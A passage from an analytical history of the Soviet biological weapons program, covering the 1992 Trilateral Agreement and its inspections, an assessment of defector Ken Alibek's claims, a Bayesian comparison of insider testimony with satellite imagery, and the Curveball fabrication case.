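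The decree proved hard to enforce. Yeltsin had promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would abolish the program and dismiss the officers who ran it. Leitenberg writes that Yeltsin did neither, and that the officers who stayed had advised him in January 1992 to continue the program. When Urban asked Gregory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, what was happening in Biopreparat, Berdennikov admitted that his ministry did not really know. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said. "So what can we do?"

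In August 1992, after new information from defectors, the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department protested again. Their letter, a copy of which Urban obtained, said that parts of the program were "being continued covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge." This let Yeltsin put things right without admitting to a lie. The claim may also have been true, though if Leitenberg is right about the January advice, Yeltsin at least knew what his officers wanted.

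### The agreement of September 1992

Officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992, and their governments issued a Joint Statement on Biological Weapons three days later. People usually call it the Trilateral Statement or the Trilateral Agreement. The visits of January 1991 took place twenty months earlier, at Gorbachev's invitation and under separately negotiated terms, though some accounts treat them as part of the agreement.

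In the statement, Russia said that it had ended offensive research, dismantled production lines and dissolved the responsible department of the Ministry of Defense. It agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. The three governments also planned working groups on subjects such as joint defensive research, converting factories and exchanging scientists. Kelly writes that only the visits to non-military sites happened, because the negotiators quickly became absorbed in the rules for visiting military ones.

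Leitenberg says that Russia committed in this document to opening the Ministry of Defense's sites as well. Kelly says that the firm commitment covered only civilian sites, and that the parties were still discussing access to military ones in 1994. Under either account, access to the military sites, which mattered most, depended on further negotiation.

The first result was an inquiry, ordered by Yeltsin, into Pasechnik's old institute. In November 1992 a commission of senior Russian academics met for four days with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian members watched. The commission found nothing improper in the institute's current work. The observers were deeply frustrated by the superficial inquiry and by the work that was still going on.

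### The visits of 1993 and 1994

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | British and American | Leningrad, Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo |
| December 1991 | Soviet | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and Swiftwater (United States) |
| October 1993 | British and American | Pokrov, Berdsk |
| January 1994 | British and American | Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February 1994 | Russian | Vigo, Groton and Plum Island (United States) |
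| March 1994 | Russian | Evans Medical, Liverpool (Britain) |

Only the visits from October 1993 onward took place under the agreement. The visiting side was supposed to give 24 hours' notice, though in Russia it often announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. Negotiators had also adopted managed access, under which the host may restrict what inspectors see to protect legitimate secrets but tries to answer their questions another way. Kelly thought this failed in Russia because it works only if the host cooperates. When an uncooperative host restricts access, the visitors become more suspicious.

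The inspectors were entitled to only four visits, so the two sides argued over where a site ended. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the plants shared their grounds with other organizations that worried the inspectors. The Russians insisted on the legal boundary and would open the neighboring premises only if the inspectors gave up another site on their list. At Pokrov, the Russians denied any connection with an associated research institute.

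Even so, the inspectors found more telling evidence than in 1991. At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk they saw large-scale production areas in hardened buildings, far stricter containment than the current work needed, and space for weapon-filling lines. These features are much harder to explain as defensive research than a test chamber is. Alibek had started his career at Omutninsk, behind a cover of farm chemicals. The team's findings were good evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty after 1975, but weak evidence about Russia in 1994, because an idle building looks much the same whether its owner has given up the work or is waiting to resume it.

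### Did reciprocity kill the process?

Davis thinks the damage dates from the first meeting with Soviet negotiators in London in 1990, when the State Department accepted the principle of reciprocity, meaning each side could visit the other's sites. *The Elephant in the Room* (Davis, 2014), his written testimony to Congress, argues that reciprocity is hard to achieve "when the problem is one-sided." The Russians could ask to see American sites they knew would stay closed and then say the Americans were the ones with something to hide, a result he calls "the perfect impasse."

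Kelly agrees that reciprocity moved attention away from Russia, and he thinks tougher negotiators might have avoided it. But he also credits it with keeping the process going. Soviet institute directors were asked to show foreigners what they had hidden for their whole careers, and a return visit probably made that easier to accept. They might not have let inspectors in at all if the inspections had gone only one way.

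The Americans did open several sites, but with difficulty. The Russians asked to visit two belonging to the drug company Pfizer. One, at Vigo in Indiana, had been a weapons plant at the end of the Second World War, and the visitors found ruins from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. The Russians also suspected Evans Medical, in Liverpool, of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, and it handled the visit comfortably with help from government advisers.

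Pfizer's anger spread through the American drug industry. Kelly names this anger as one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the BWC in July 2001. Investigating one country that had broken the treaty thus helped to defeat a plan for inspecting all its members. Kelly also points out that the American companies faced something closer to a surprise inspection than the Russian institutes did, since the institutes belonged to the state and had clearly prepared.

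### How the talks ended

The three governments met in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that October. The British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own former programs. Russia offered nothing comparable in April, and its presentation in October fell far short of what the British and Americans had hoped for. Proposed rules would have limited each future visit to two days and a narrowly defined site. Senior diplomats met again in October 1995, but they achieved little and added another topic to the list of disputes.

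Leitenberg blames Russia's negotiators, who "ran these negotiations into the ground" while Yeltsin lost interest despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Kelly puts more of the blame on his own side, citing a lack of collective resolve and competition from other Russian issues that looked easier to solve. By his account, the last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, who never answered it. Russian obstruction explains why the visits revealed so little, but the unanswered letter suggests that Washington had given up as well.

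By then the inspectors had seen only civilian parts of the program. Kelly considered even Biopreparat peripheral, an organization that lent respectability and expertise to the military sites nobody would show him. American and European aid later did more than the inspections to open the civilian sites. Leitenberg says that paying to convert Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture facilities brought access and assurance that their work was now legitimate. Kelly, writing twelve years earlier, thought such schemes rarely revealed past work or gave convincing proof of compliance, and he worried that many of the old directors were still in charge. The two judgments are compatible, because a funder can watch a laboratory's new work without learning what it did before. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

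Davis complains of a myth that Russia had admitted its program, destroyed its weapons and opened its facilities, and says that officials became reluctant to reopen a problem that everyone else thought was settled. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials abandoned Yeltsin's admission and went back to claiming that the program had been purely defensive and had broken no law.

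## What did Alibek add in 1992, and which of his claims have held up?

Ken Alibek knew Biopreparat from its headquarters, whereas Pasechnik had known it mainly from one institute. Alibek had run a production plant, taken part in war planning and dealt every week with the officers who commissioned the weapons. Later evidence mostly supports what he said about his own work. It gives much less support to claims he based on what colleagues told him or inferred from published research, including several of his most alarming ones.

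### From Stepnogorsk to headquarters

Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was born in Kazakhstan in 1950 and studied military medicine in Tomsk, Siberia. He started work at Omutninsk, moved to Berdsk, returned to Omutninsk as deputy director, and then ran the plant at Stepnogorsk. He moved to Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters in 1987. A year later, aged thirty-eight, he became the youngest first deputy chief in its history. Alibek and Handelman describe older scientists who openly resented taking orders from a man they had once supervised.

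The job also covered ordinary factories that made antibiotics and vaccines for the public. By his own account, Alibek drafted a memorandum in the spring of 1990 asking Gorbachev to end Biopreparat's weapons work. Gorbachev agreed, but somebody slipped a paragraph into the decree that ordered the organization to stay ready for future production. Alibek used the decree to start dismantling production lines, and his opponents could use the extra paragraph to keep what was left. This account needs some caution because it flatters Alibek, who in 1989 had authorized a special grant of 100,000 roubles for one of the program's most ambitious virus projects.

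### A tour of American sites

Alibek was on the Soviet team that toured four American sites in December 1991. He arrived convinced that the United States had a secret program. In Moscow, a Soviet military intelligence officer had shown the team surveillance photographs and spoken very confidently about weapons work.

At Fort Detrick, in Maryland, the visitors asked to see a round building that their briefing had identified as a test chamber. The Americans said there was nothing there. The visitors insisted, and the bus took them to a tall cone with its doors open and a heap of grayish powder inside. A colonel tasted the powder, which was road salt. Another officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and started pulling tiles from the ceiling. In Arkansas, a colonel stopped the bus and climbed a structure to check that it was a water tower.

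Alibek changed his mind because the American sites were so small and neglected. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, and he put the Soviet number at two thousand. At Dugway, in Utah, one complex looked so much like part of Stepnogorsk that it alarmed him, but the doors had rusted and there were no animals or cages. In a disused building at Pine Bluff, he found a notebook on the dusty floor with entries from 1973.

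Even though Alibek had run the plant that Dugway resembled, the resemblance misled him. The rust and dust were better evidence, although a suspicious visitor could call them a disguise. One of the colonels dismissed the whole trip as "eyewash." The officers also had a reason not to be convinced. Alibek says in Frontline's television interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the 15th Directorate had threatened to fire subordinates who found no sign of an American program.

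The team's ten-page report contained no sign of an American program, so Biopreparat director Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the visits had proved one existed. The 15th Directorate sent the Kremlin its own recommendation that Russia continue offensive research.

### Resignation and escape

Alibek left the army on 13 January 1992 and resigned from Biopreparat soon afterwards. Kalinin refused to release him and called him a traitor, but Alibek handed in his passes and became the Moscow representative of a Kazakh bank. His telephones began to click. Policemen appeared outside his building, only when he was in town, and noted when he came and went. A business associate remarked to him that he was carrying a lot of secret information in his head.

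In June 1992 Kazakhstan's new Ministry of Defense invited Alibek to an interview. He hoped to organize a health service for the army, but an official showed him a draft agreement for the ministry and Biopreparat to run Stepnogorsk jointly. A second official offered to make him a major general in charge of a "medical-biological directorate." When Alibek asked what that meant, the man replied, "You know exactly what we mean." Alibek reminded him of the BWC and walked out.

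Alibek now had few prospects in either country, and a friend in the KGB told him he would never get permission to leave Russia with his family. On the American tour he had met Lisa Bronson, a Defense Department official, and had half-jokingly asked her about jobs. He got a message to her through a Russian businesswoman living in New York. When he visited New York in September, the Americans urged him, through the same woman, to stay. He went back for his wife and three children, and the family flew out of Moscow in October. Alibek has kept the details secret to protect people in several countries who helped him, so nobody can check that part of his story.

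### What he could add to Pasechnik's account

Alibek could explain how the parts of the program fitted together. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production, had given Biopreparat a five-year plan with nearly three hundred projects. A biological weapons directorate followed each project until the weapon was ready for the Ministry of Defense. Alibek also told Frontline that the army kept plague at Kirov and smallpox at Zagorsk, and made anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

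Alibek could also explain why the staff at Koltsovo had contradicted one another about smallpox in front of the inspectors in January 1991. Biopreparat wanted to move the Soviet Union's legal stock of the virus from Moscow to Koltsovo as a cover story for weapons research already under way. Alibek says he asked the health minister several times for the transfer. The ministry refused in 1990, but the stock moved to Koltsovo in 1994. The move fits his account, though the officials who approved it may have had other reasons.

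Alibek's most dramatic evidence concerned war plans. Late in the winter of 1988, General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the 15th Directorate, called him to army headquarters to meet three colonels from the General Staff, whose unit was responsible for arming bombers and missiles with biological weapons. Lebedinsky said that leaders at the highest level had decided to put disease agents on the SS-18, a giant intercontinental missile, and asked how long the preparations would take. Alibek worked out an answer on a notepad, and it pleased the colonels. He writes that he did not think at all about the millions of people the plan would kill.

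This is a fairly modest first-hand claim about a meeting. Alibek had never met anyone from the colonels' unit before, and he admits that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would use its weapons. The colonels named no cities. In his memoir he says New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up as targets in later meetings, but on television he said only that "we can assume" cities of that type would be targets.

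Alibek believed he had given the Americans their first comprehensive picture of the program, which is probably fair for the factories and the chain of command. But Pasechnik had described the civilian network three years earlier, so the specialists could compare the accounts of two senior men who had no chance to agree on a story.

### The debriefing in Virginia

Nearly every weekday morning during his first year in America, Alibek drove to an office building in a small Virginia city, where he answered questions from the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, Defense and Agriculture. He had expected an atmosphere of espionage, but the sessions felt more like academic seminars.

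The sessions often frustrated Alibek. By his account, the officials mostly wanted to know how much of the stockpile and production capacity the Russians had shut down, and which laboratories they had destroyed. Few asked what the weapons could do, and the officials paid only cursory attention to the genetic research. One defense analyst told him, "We're only interested in what you know," and not in what he thought could happen.

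This was a sound rule for handling a witness. Alibek was a scientist and administrator, not a strategist, and his worst claims went beyond what he knew. But he did know what his own weapons could do, and the officials seem to have missed their chance to learn that from him. The timing partly explains their questions. Russia had promised to end its program the month before he arrived, and Washington wanted to know how far the shutdown had gone. The officials may also have already learned much of the rest from Pasechnik. The only detailed public account of the sessions is Alibek's own, and the officials might remember them differently.

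Alibek felt that nobody understood him until Bill Patrick, who had run weapons development at Fort Detrick until 1969, joined the sessions about two months after they began. Patrick's business card carried a skull and crossbones, which made Alibek laugh even though he couldn't read the words. They had worked on many of the same technical problems, and Patrick buried his head in his hands when Alibek described the Soviet solutions.

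The United States had given up its biological weapons 23 years earlier, so few Americans still had the experience to question a weapons maker closely. Patrick, then in his late sixties, was one of them. His belief in Alibek therefore counts for a good deal, but he was not neutral. He had scoffed at low estimates of the release in the dispute over Sverdlovsk, and he later wrote a secret history of the two countries' programs with Alibek.

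Patrick did not settle every argument. Peter Jahrling, an Army scientist who attended some of the early sessions, called the idea of a weapon combining smallpox and Ebola "sheer fantasy." His comment was only about that idea, and Alibek does not report that Jahrling rejected the rest of his story.

Sergei Popov could have told officials more about the genetic work than Alibek could, because he had done such research in the laboratory at Koltsovo and Obolensk, while Alibek knew about it mostly from reports. Popov also left Russia in 1992, but he says that nobody questioned him for eight years. The delay made him less useful as a check on Alibek, who was calling him "my friend and my coworker now" by the time he gave an interview to the television series NOVA.

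The US government did not publicize Alibek's defection. Newspapers mentioned a "second biological defector" in 1993 and 1994, but the public did not learn who he was until 1998, when he testified before Congress and gave the interview published in Tucker (1999), *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union*.

### How his main claims stand

| Claim | First-hand? | Later evidence | Present standing |
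|---|---|---|---|
| The program had over 60,000 people, about 32,000 of them under him | Yes for Biopreparat, no for the rest | Historians give a total of 65,000 | Sound as an order of magnitude |
| Stepnogorsk could mass-produce weapons in wartime | Yes, he had run it | American teams saw the plant | Confirmed, except for the exact capacity |
| All the sites together could make many hundreds of tons of agents a year | Partly | US agencies thought his output figures exaggerated | Possible as capacity, doubtful as actual output |
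| Planners meant to put biological warheads on SS-18 missiles | Yes, for one meeting | Historians say no such warhead entered service | Planning plausible, deployment doubtful |
| Koltsovo combined smallpox with another virus | He authorized the project but did not see the result | His own accounts conflict | Attempt credible, success unproven |
| An accident at a Chinese weapons laboratory caused two epidemics | No, he read intelligence reports | No public confirmation | Unsupported |
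| Russia continued offensive work after 1992 | Only up to his departure | Military sites stayed closed, and Washington now alleges a program | Alleged officially, not publicly proven |

### People, plants and tons

Alibek's figure for the workforce has held up well, partly because he later qualified it. He said in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), a statement to Congress, that over 60,000 people were involved in research, development and production. When he testified again the next year, he used almost the same sentence but added "to varying degrees," which made the claim more accurate because the payroll included many civilian jobs.

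Leitenberg and Zilinskas arrived at 65,000, though their history draws on insiders too. American officials who later paid for work at the former weapons sites provide separate support. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the complex proved more extensive than most analysts had realized when the aid began.

Stepnogorsk is the best test of Alibek's claims, because he had run the plant and Kazakhstan let Americans inside. Andrew Weber, an American diplomat, visited with a small team in 1995 and saw a hall of industrial fermenters several stories high. In 1998 Kazakhstan agreed to dismantle the whole complex in exchange for millions of dollars from the United States. Visitors could confirm that it was an enormous weapons plant, but not how much it would have made. The usual estimate is about 300 tons of anthrax agent in a wartime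 production run, but the plant was built to start up if war came, and nobody ever ran it that way long enough to test the estimate.

The same difficulty affects his totals for the whole program. In 1998 he told Congress that all the facilities together had a capacity of many hundreds of tons a year. This figure can be mistaken for actual output, and American agencies thought his output figures were exaggerated. When Frontline asked for the total in storage, he replied that nobody had calculated it that way and offered "dozens or even hundreds of tons," a range too wide to be much use. He may never have seen a full inventory, because the stocks belonged to the Ministry of Defense and not to Biopreparat.

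Alibek was also inconsistent about when the stocks disappeared. He told Frontline that the military destroyed them around the end of the 1980s, but in his 1998 statement he listed their destruction among the results of Yeltsin's 1992 decree. Leitenberg found that destruction began in late 1989 and that stocks remained in 1990, which suggests that the process took some time and that Alibek simplified it differently in each account.

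### Missiles and hybrid viruses

Alibek writes that by the 1970s the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles to carry biological agents. But Carus (2014), reviewing a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports their conclusion that no biological warhead for such a missile ever entered service, "contrary to what others have claimed."

The historians may well be right, but they had very little evidence, and Russia still keeps the relevant records secret. Carus points out that they could describe only two Soviet biological weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, and he finds it hard to believe that so large a program had produced so little. Alibek's meeting could have happened as he says without any missile carrying a biological warhead, since general staffs plan many things they never carry out. His claim about the 1970s is weaker, because he was a student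 or a junior scientist for most of that decade and could not have known about missile deployments at the time.

The claims about hybrid viruses are harder to defend, because Alibek contradicted himself. In 1998 he told Congress that scientists had created a strain in the late 1980s that combined smallpox with a virus that attacks the brain. According to his memoir, published a year later, a young virologist at Koltsovo proposed the project in 1989 and reported success in 1990, but only with a relative of smallpox that is used as a vaccine. The virologist's team then started on smallpox itself. Alibek writes that he was not confident it would work, and that he lost track of it while preparing for foreign inspectors.

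The memoir is the more believable account because it gives names and dates, and because Alibek admits ignorance where he could easily have boasted. If the memoir is right, the statement to Congress presented an attempt as a success. Alibek's 1999 testimony mentions combined viruses only as a goal of the research.

There is even less evidence for a smallpox and Ebola hybrid. Alibek says Biopreparat planned to study whether such a weapon was feasible, and that he has "no way of knowing" whether anyone made it. In early 1994, after his formal debriefing had ended, he became worried when he came across a paper by the Koltsovo team in a scientific journal. Later papers alarmed him further. He took them as the next steps in a plan he had approved himself, and he doubted the medical reasons the scientists gave.

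American officials replied that one cannot infer intentions from the nature of research, and that the work should count as peaceful until there was a compelling reason to think otherwise. This is the dual-use problem again, but Alibek, unlike an ordinary reader, knew the purpose of the same laboratory's work a few years earlier. His knowledge justified asking questions and sending inspectors, but it did not show what the scientists intended in 1994, by which time the laboratory had lost thousands of staff and badly needed foreign money.

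Some scientists whom Alibek respected also objected that nobody would need a hybrid, since each disease was deadly enough. Alibek answered that weapons makers have never been satisfied with weapons that were deadly enough, and gave the hydrogen bomb as an example. His argument is stronger than theirs. Doug MacEachin of the CIA had made a similar mistake when he assumed that a nuclear power would not bother with biological weapons. But Alibek's reply is not evidence that anyone made the virus.

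### What he heard about other countries

As first deputy chief, Alibek received secret reports twice a month on biological weapons work around the world. His claim about China comes from these reports. Soviet satellites had photographed what looked like a large fermenting plant and a high-containment laboratory near a nuclear test site. Other sources reported two epidemics of hemorrhagic fever in the area in the late 1980s, where the disease had been unknown. From this evidence, Soviet analysts concluded that there had been an accident at a weapons laboratory.

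The analysts' reasoning was much like the American reasoning about Sverdlovsk, which turned out to be right. But the Americans also had informants, and investigators later confirmed the cause in Sverdlovsk itself. The claim about China rests only on Alibek's recollections of unpublished reports. His memoir places the test site in the northeast of the country, while China's nuclear testing ground, Lop Nur, is in the northwest. Soviet military intelligence, one of the services that supplied his reports, had also prepared the briefing that sent him to inspect what turned out to be road salt.

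Several of his other reports about foreign programs had the same weakness:

- Kalinin came back from Cuba in 1990 convinced that the country had an active weapons program. The US government also suspected Cuba, but later removed it from its list.
- A United Nations employee told Alibek that Iraq had bought equipment suitable for weapons work after a deal with Russia fell through. Inspectors had not found the equipment by the time they left Iraq in 1998.
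- An officer of the 15th Directorate told him that Soviet aircraft had attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders, a disease of horses that people can catch, between 1982 and 1984.

There is slight support for the Afghan story. When Alibek mentioned it in a debriefing, an American intelligence official was visibly startled and said there had been periodic reports of unexplained outbreaks among the guerrillas. But disease is common in any long war in a poor country, and the officer may have been showing off.

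Alibek also told Congress that Soviet forces had very likely used tularemia, a disease carried by rodents, against German troops in 1942. He was born eight years later and called this his own analysis. Tularemia occurs naturally in southern Russia, and rodents can live on crops abandoned during war, so natural causes could explain the outbreak.

### Did the work continue after 1992?

Alibek's best evidence on this question is the interview in Kazakhstan. He saw the draft agreement on Stepnogorsk in June 1992, two months after Yeltsin banned offensive work. If he reported it accurately, people at Biopreparat were still making plans for the plant. He suspected that Kalinin had arranged the offer to keep control of both the plant and him, but he had no proof and was not sure that Kazakhstan's president knew about the offer.

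Alibek relied on the same public signs as other observers for anything after October 1992. The military laboratories stayed closed, Russian officials denied much of the old program, and the men who had run it won promotions. Kalinin was still a general five years after the normal retirement age. Alibek also quoted a remark, reprinted by a Russian newspaper in 1998, in which the commander of the military site in Sverdlovsk spoke about rebuilding what had been destroyed there in the late 1980s.

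These are good reasons for suspicion, but Alibek sometimes treated them as proof. When Frontline asked why Russia would not open the military sites, he answered, "Because they conduct work in this area." He then said, more accurately, that until outsiders saw the sites, nobody could say what capability Russia had.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Koltsovo lost an estimated 3,500 staff between the late 1980s and 1994, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and Obolensk lost more than half its staff between 1990 and 1996. The large civilian effort Alibek had helped run was shrinking. A smaller military one could have survived, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the program as continuing under the Russian Federation "at least into the 1990s." Since 2021 the State Department has asserted in its compliance reports that Russia maintains an offensive program.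 It has not published enough evidence for outsiders to check this assertion, which even if true would not show that Alibek had read the journals correctly in the 1990s.

Russian officials resented him. In August 1998 the director of a Biopreparat institute met him in a Virginia hotel bar and warned him against going back to Moscow. The director said Kalinin was telling people that Alibek would not get out again if he returned, and added that it would be easy to find someone to kill him. Another official, Oleg Ignatiev, told an American guest that he had bought two pet monkeys, named them Pasechnik and Alibekov, and beat one or the other when he was in a bad mood. Alibek concluded that his old colleagues feared what he knew about the present, but anger at him for giving away their secrets would explain their behavior equally well.

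### Did business affect his warnings?

Alibek made a career out of biological defense. When he testified in 1998 he worked for Battelle, a research contractor, and by 1999 he was chief scientist at Hadron, another contractor. In *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (Los Angeles Times, 2007), David Willman reported about $28 million in federal grants and contracts connected with Alibek. While warning officials about biological weapons, Alibek was also raising money for a drug factory in Ukraine that he hoped would supply the US government's emergency stockpile.

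Experts told Willman that they doubted some of Alibek's second-hand claims. Alibek had also said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, but no biological weapons turned up after the 2003 invasion. Many people without contracts made the same mistake, but Alibek's authority came from having worked in the Soviet program, which gave him no special knowledge of Iraq.

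Alibek told the Los Angeles Times that he had approached the subject as a scientist and wanted people to know more about the danger. He also told the paper that an attack could kill "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of people. In the late 1990s he had told Frontline that the worst case for an attack on New York would be millions of deaths. The two estimates are for different events, but his warnings had grown, even though he had learned nothing new from inside a weapons program since.

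Some points count in his favor. He describes approaches from South Korea, France and a friend with connections to the Israeli government, at least one of which promised a good deal of money, and says he avoided them partly because his knowledge might help someone make weapons. In 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times, he reversed his earlier position on Russia, and it's hard to see how playing down a threat would have helped his business. He also gave his original account in 1992 and 1993, before he had a company or any contracts to protect.

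Outsiders cannot read Alibek's original account. All of his public accounts date from 1998 or later, when he was already working for contractors. If the government released the debriefing records, historians could see which claims he made at the start and which he added or enlarged later.

His scientific judgment also attracted criticism. In 2003 he and another professor suggested that smallpox vaccination might increase resistance to HIV. Two leading medical journals rejected the work, though an immunology journal published a paper on the idea in 2010. Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, called it "straight off the wall." The episode has no bearing on what Alibek saw at Stepnogorsk, but it suggests that he could become attached to a hypothesis before he had enough evidence for it. His reading of the Koltsovo papers may be another example.

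### How other accounts compare

Popov agrees with Alibek that Biopreparat's scientists were trying to give familiar microbes new and more harmful properties. He worked on this himself, so that aim is not in serious doubt. But because he and Alibek became colleagues, Popov's account of his own laboratory work is stronger evidence than his agreement with Alibek about the program in general.

Igor Domaradskij, who had headed the council that oversaw Biopreparat's research, is a more independent witness because he stayed in Russia, had no American hosts to impress, and published his memoir there before Alibek's appeared. His account supports the main outline of Alibek's, including the civilian front and the heavy investment in genetics, but he thought the results had never justified the cost. Alibek's memoir describes "spectacular breakthroughs" and a program more successful than the Kremlin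 had dared to hope.

Both men had reasons for their views. Domaradskij had quarreled with his superiors and felt they had wasted his work, while Alibek had risen to the top and later tried to warn an audience he thought complacent. Leitenberg's finding that the 1990 stockpile held no genetically modified agents supports Domaradskij's view, at least on the genetic research. Alibek had more to be proud of in production, where he had spent most of his career.

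Leitenberg and Zilinskas had a wider range of sources than either memoir. According to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, they used interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. They confirm the size and purpose of the program that Alibek described, but reject the claim that it had put biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. According to Carus, they still depended heavily on people from the civilian side, mostly laboratory scientists and their managers. Alibek remains one of the few named insiders to have discussed the stockpiles and war plans, and he learned much of what he knew about them over cigarettes with officers.

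## How does insider testimony compare with technical means?

Pasechnik and Alibek could explain Biopreparat's purpose, which decades of photographs had not revealed. Satellites and other technical means can show where a site is, how large it is and roughly when construction began, without anyone inside having to defect. A government that depends on insiders may wait many years for one, and that person may lie.

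### Purpose, capacity and coverage

Images mostly show a site's capacity. From photographs of Vozrozhdeniye Island, for example, analysts could count the buildings but could not settle the site's purpose for decades. Insiders tend to know what a site is for but are less reliable about scale. Alibek knew exactly what Stepnogorsk was for, but his figures for the whole program's output were much less reliable.

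Satellites can photograph every factory in a country, including those no defector has heard of, but a weapons plant and a vaccine plant may look the same from above. An insider can describe only what he learned through his job and his friends, and later inspections can have the same gaps. The inspectors of January 1991 saw only institutes that Pasechnik had known well, so they could test his account but could not discover much that he had missed.

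*The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, a chapter of a US commission's 2005 report on intelligence failures over Iraq, concludes that traditional intelligence collection works poorly, or not at all, against biological threats. American agencies had greatly overestimated Iraq's biological program in 2002 and had earlier failed to notice how ambitious al-Qaeda's program in Afghanistan was. The commission thought the agencies were neglecting a large stream of relevant information, much of it public.

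### How long is the wait for a defector?

Biopreparat's huge staff did little to expose it because senior defections were so rare. Smithson estimates that about 30,000 of its people worked in the weapons program, and Pasechnik defected fifteen years after Biopreparat started in 1974. That is one senior defector in at most about 450,000 person-years of work. The true number of person-years is lower because the organization took time to grow.

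Even if each employee had only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of telling the West, independently of everyone else, the workforce would have produced three informants a year, or 45 by 1989. Luck cannot explain why the actual number was so much lower, even if censored files conceal a few minor informants. Most employees must have had a much smaller chance, and their chances were not independent, because the same security system controlled them all.

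It makes more sense to count only the people who knew the whole program and could travel. If there were fifty of them, each with a 1 in 500 chance of defecting in any year, one would defect every ten years on average. There would still be a 22 percent chance that nobody came forward in fifteen years, and a 14 percent chance that nobody did in twenty. Nobody has measured how many such people there were or how likely they were to defect.

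These inputs give a result close to the historical record, but that proves nothing, since anyone could choose numbers that did. Pasechnik only roughly fits the description, because he knew little of the military side and had never traveled abroad before 1989. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter. On these assumptions, hiring another ten thousand technicians would not shorten the wait, while giving another fifty people full knowledge and a passport would halve it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same uncertainty in whistleblower programs, whose effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

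The chance of a defection also changes over time. Pasechnik left when communist rule in Eastern Europe was collapsing, and Alibek and Popov left after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The weakening of the state probably made all insiders more likely to defect at the same time. If this is typical, insiders are most likely to talk when a government is losing control, which may be long after its rivals most needed the information.

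Satellites can return to a site on a schedule, and analysts can re-examine old images when they learn something new, as they did for Sverdlovsk after émigrés told them where to look.

### How far should the evidence change an opinion?

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. The revised odds that a program exists are the original odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if the program exists, divided by the chance of seeing it if the program does not.

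An analyst might start with even odds that a plant makes weapons, then get a satellite image of it. A weapons plant would look like the one in the image nine times out of ten, and a civilian plant would eight times out of ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125, so the probability that the plant makes weapons rises from 50 percent to only 53 percent. The increase is small because the image fits a civilian plant almost as well as a weapons plant.

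Suppose an insider describes a secret program, and such testimony is 25 times more likely if the program exists than if it does not. The testimony raises the probability that the program exists from 50 percent to 96 percent. But if fabricators are ten times more common, exactly the same account is only 2.5 times more likely when the program is real, and the probability rises to just 71 percent. This ignores fabricators who happen to be right.

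All the inputs in the table are assumptions. Because the starting probability also affects the result, the table adds a skeptic who begins at 5 percent and a believer who begins at 80 percent.

| Evidence | Ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image of a dual-use plant | 1.125 | 6% | 53% | 82% |
| Testimony, fabricators rare | 25 | 57% | 96% | 99% |
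| Testimony, fabricators ten times commoner | 2.5 | 12% | 71% | 91% |

Even a very good witness could reasonably leave a skeptic such as Doug MacEachin unsure, while a poor one could make someone who already believed in the program confident.

On these figures, 28 images would equal one good witness, but only if each image were independent evidence, and in practice they rarely are. A second photograph of the same plant adds almost nothing, and photographs of 28 different plants may all have the same civilian explanation. Testimony has the same limit, since a hundred reports from one man all depend on his reliability.

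This example deliberately uses a weak image. Some physical evidence is much stronger, such as the hardened production buildings that inspectors saw inside former Soviet plants. Testimony also becomes more valuable each time it passes a check that a fabricator would probably fail.

### Curveball

In 2000 American intelligence began receiving reports from a fabricator and treated him as a good witness. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, and his real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan, according to the National Security Archive (2007), a research group that publishes declassified documents. He said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories and that he had worked on the project.

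Curveball's timing helped him. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* recounts that United Nations inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and that Western agencies were desperate for new sources. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

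American agencies had previously judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, they stated with "high confidence" that it had them. Their evidence for the mobile laboratories came mainly from Curveball. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

The laboratories did not exist. After the invasion, investigators learned from Curveball's former supervisors that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he said its secret work began. He said he was present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed he was outside Iraq at the time. The men he named as the project's designers had never heard of him. American officials at first identified two captured trailers as the laboratories he had described, but a detailed investigation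 found they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA suspected he had lied to win permanent asylum and formally withdrew his reports in May 2004.

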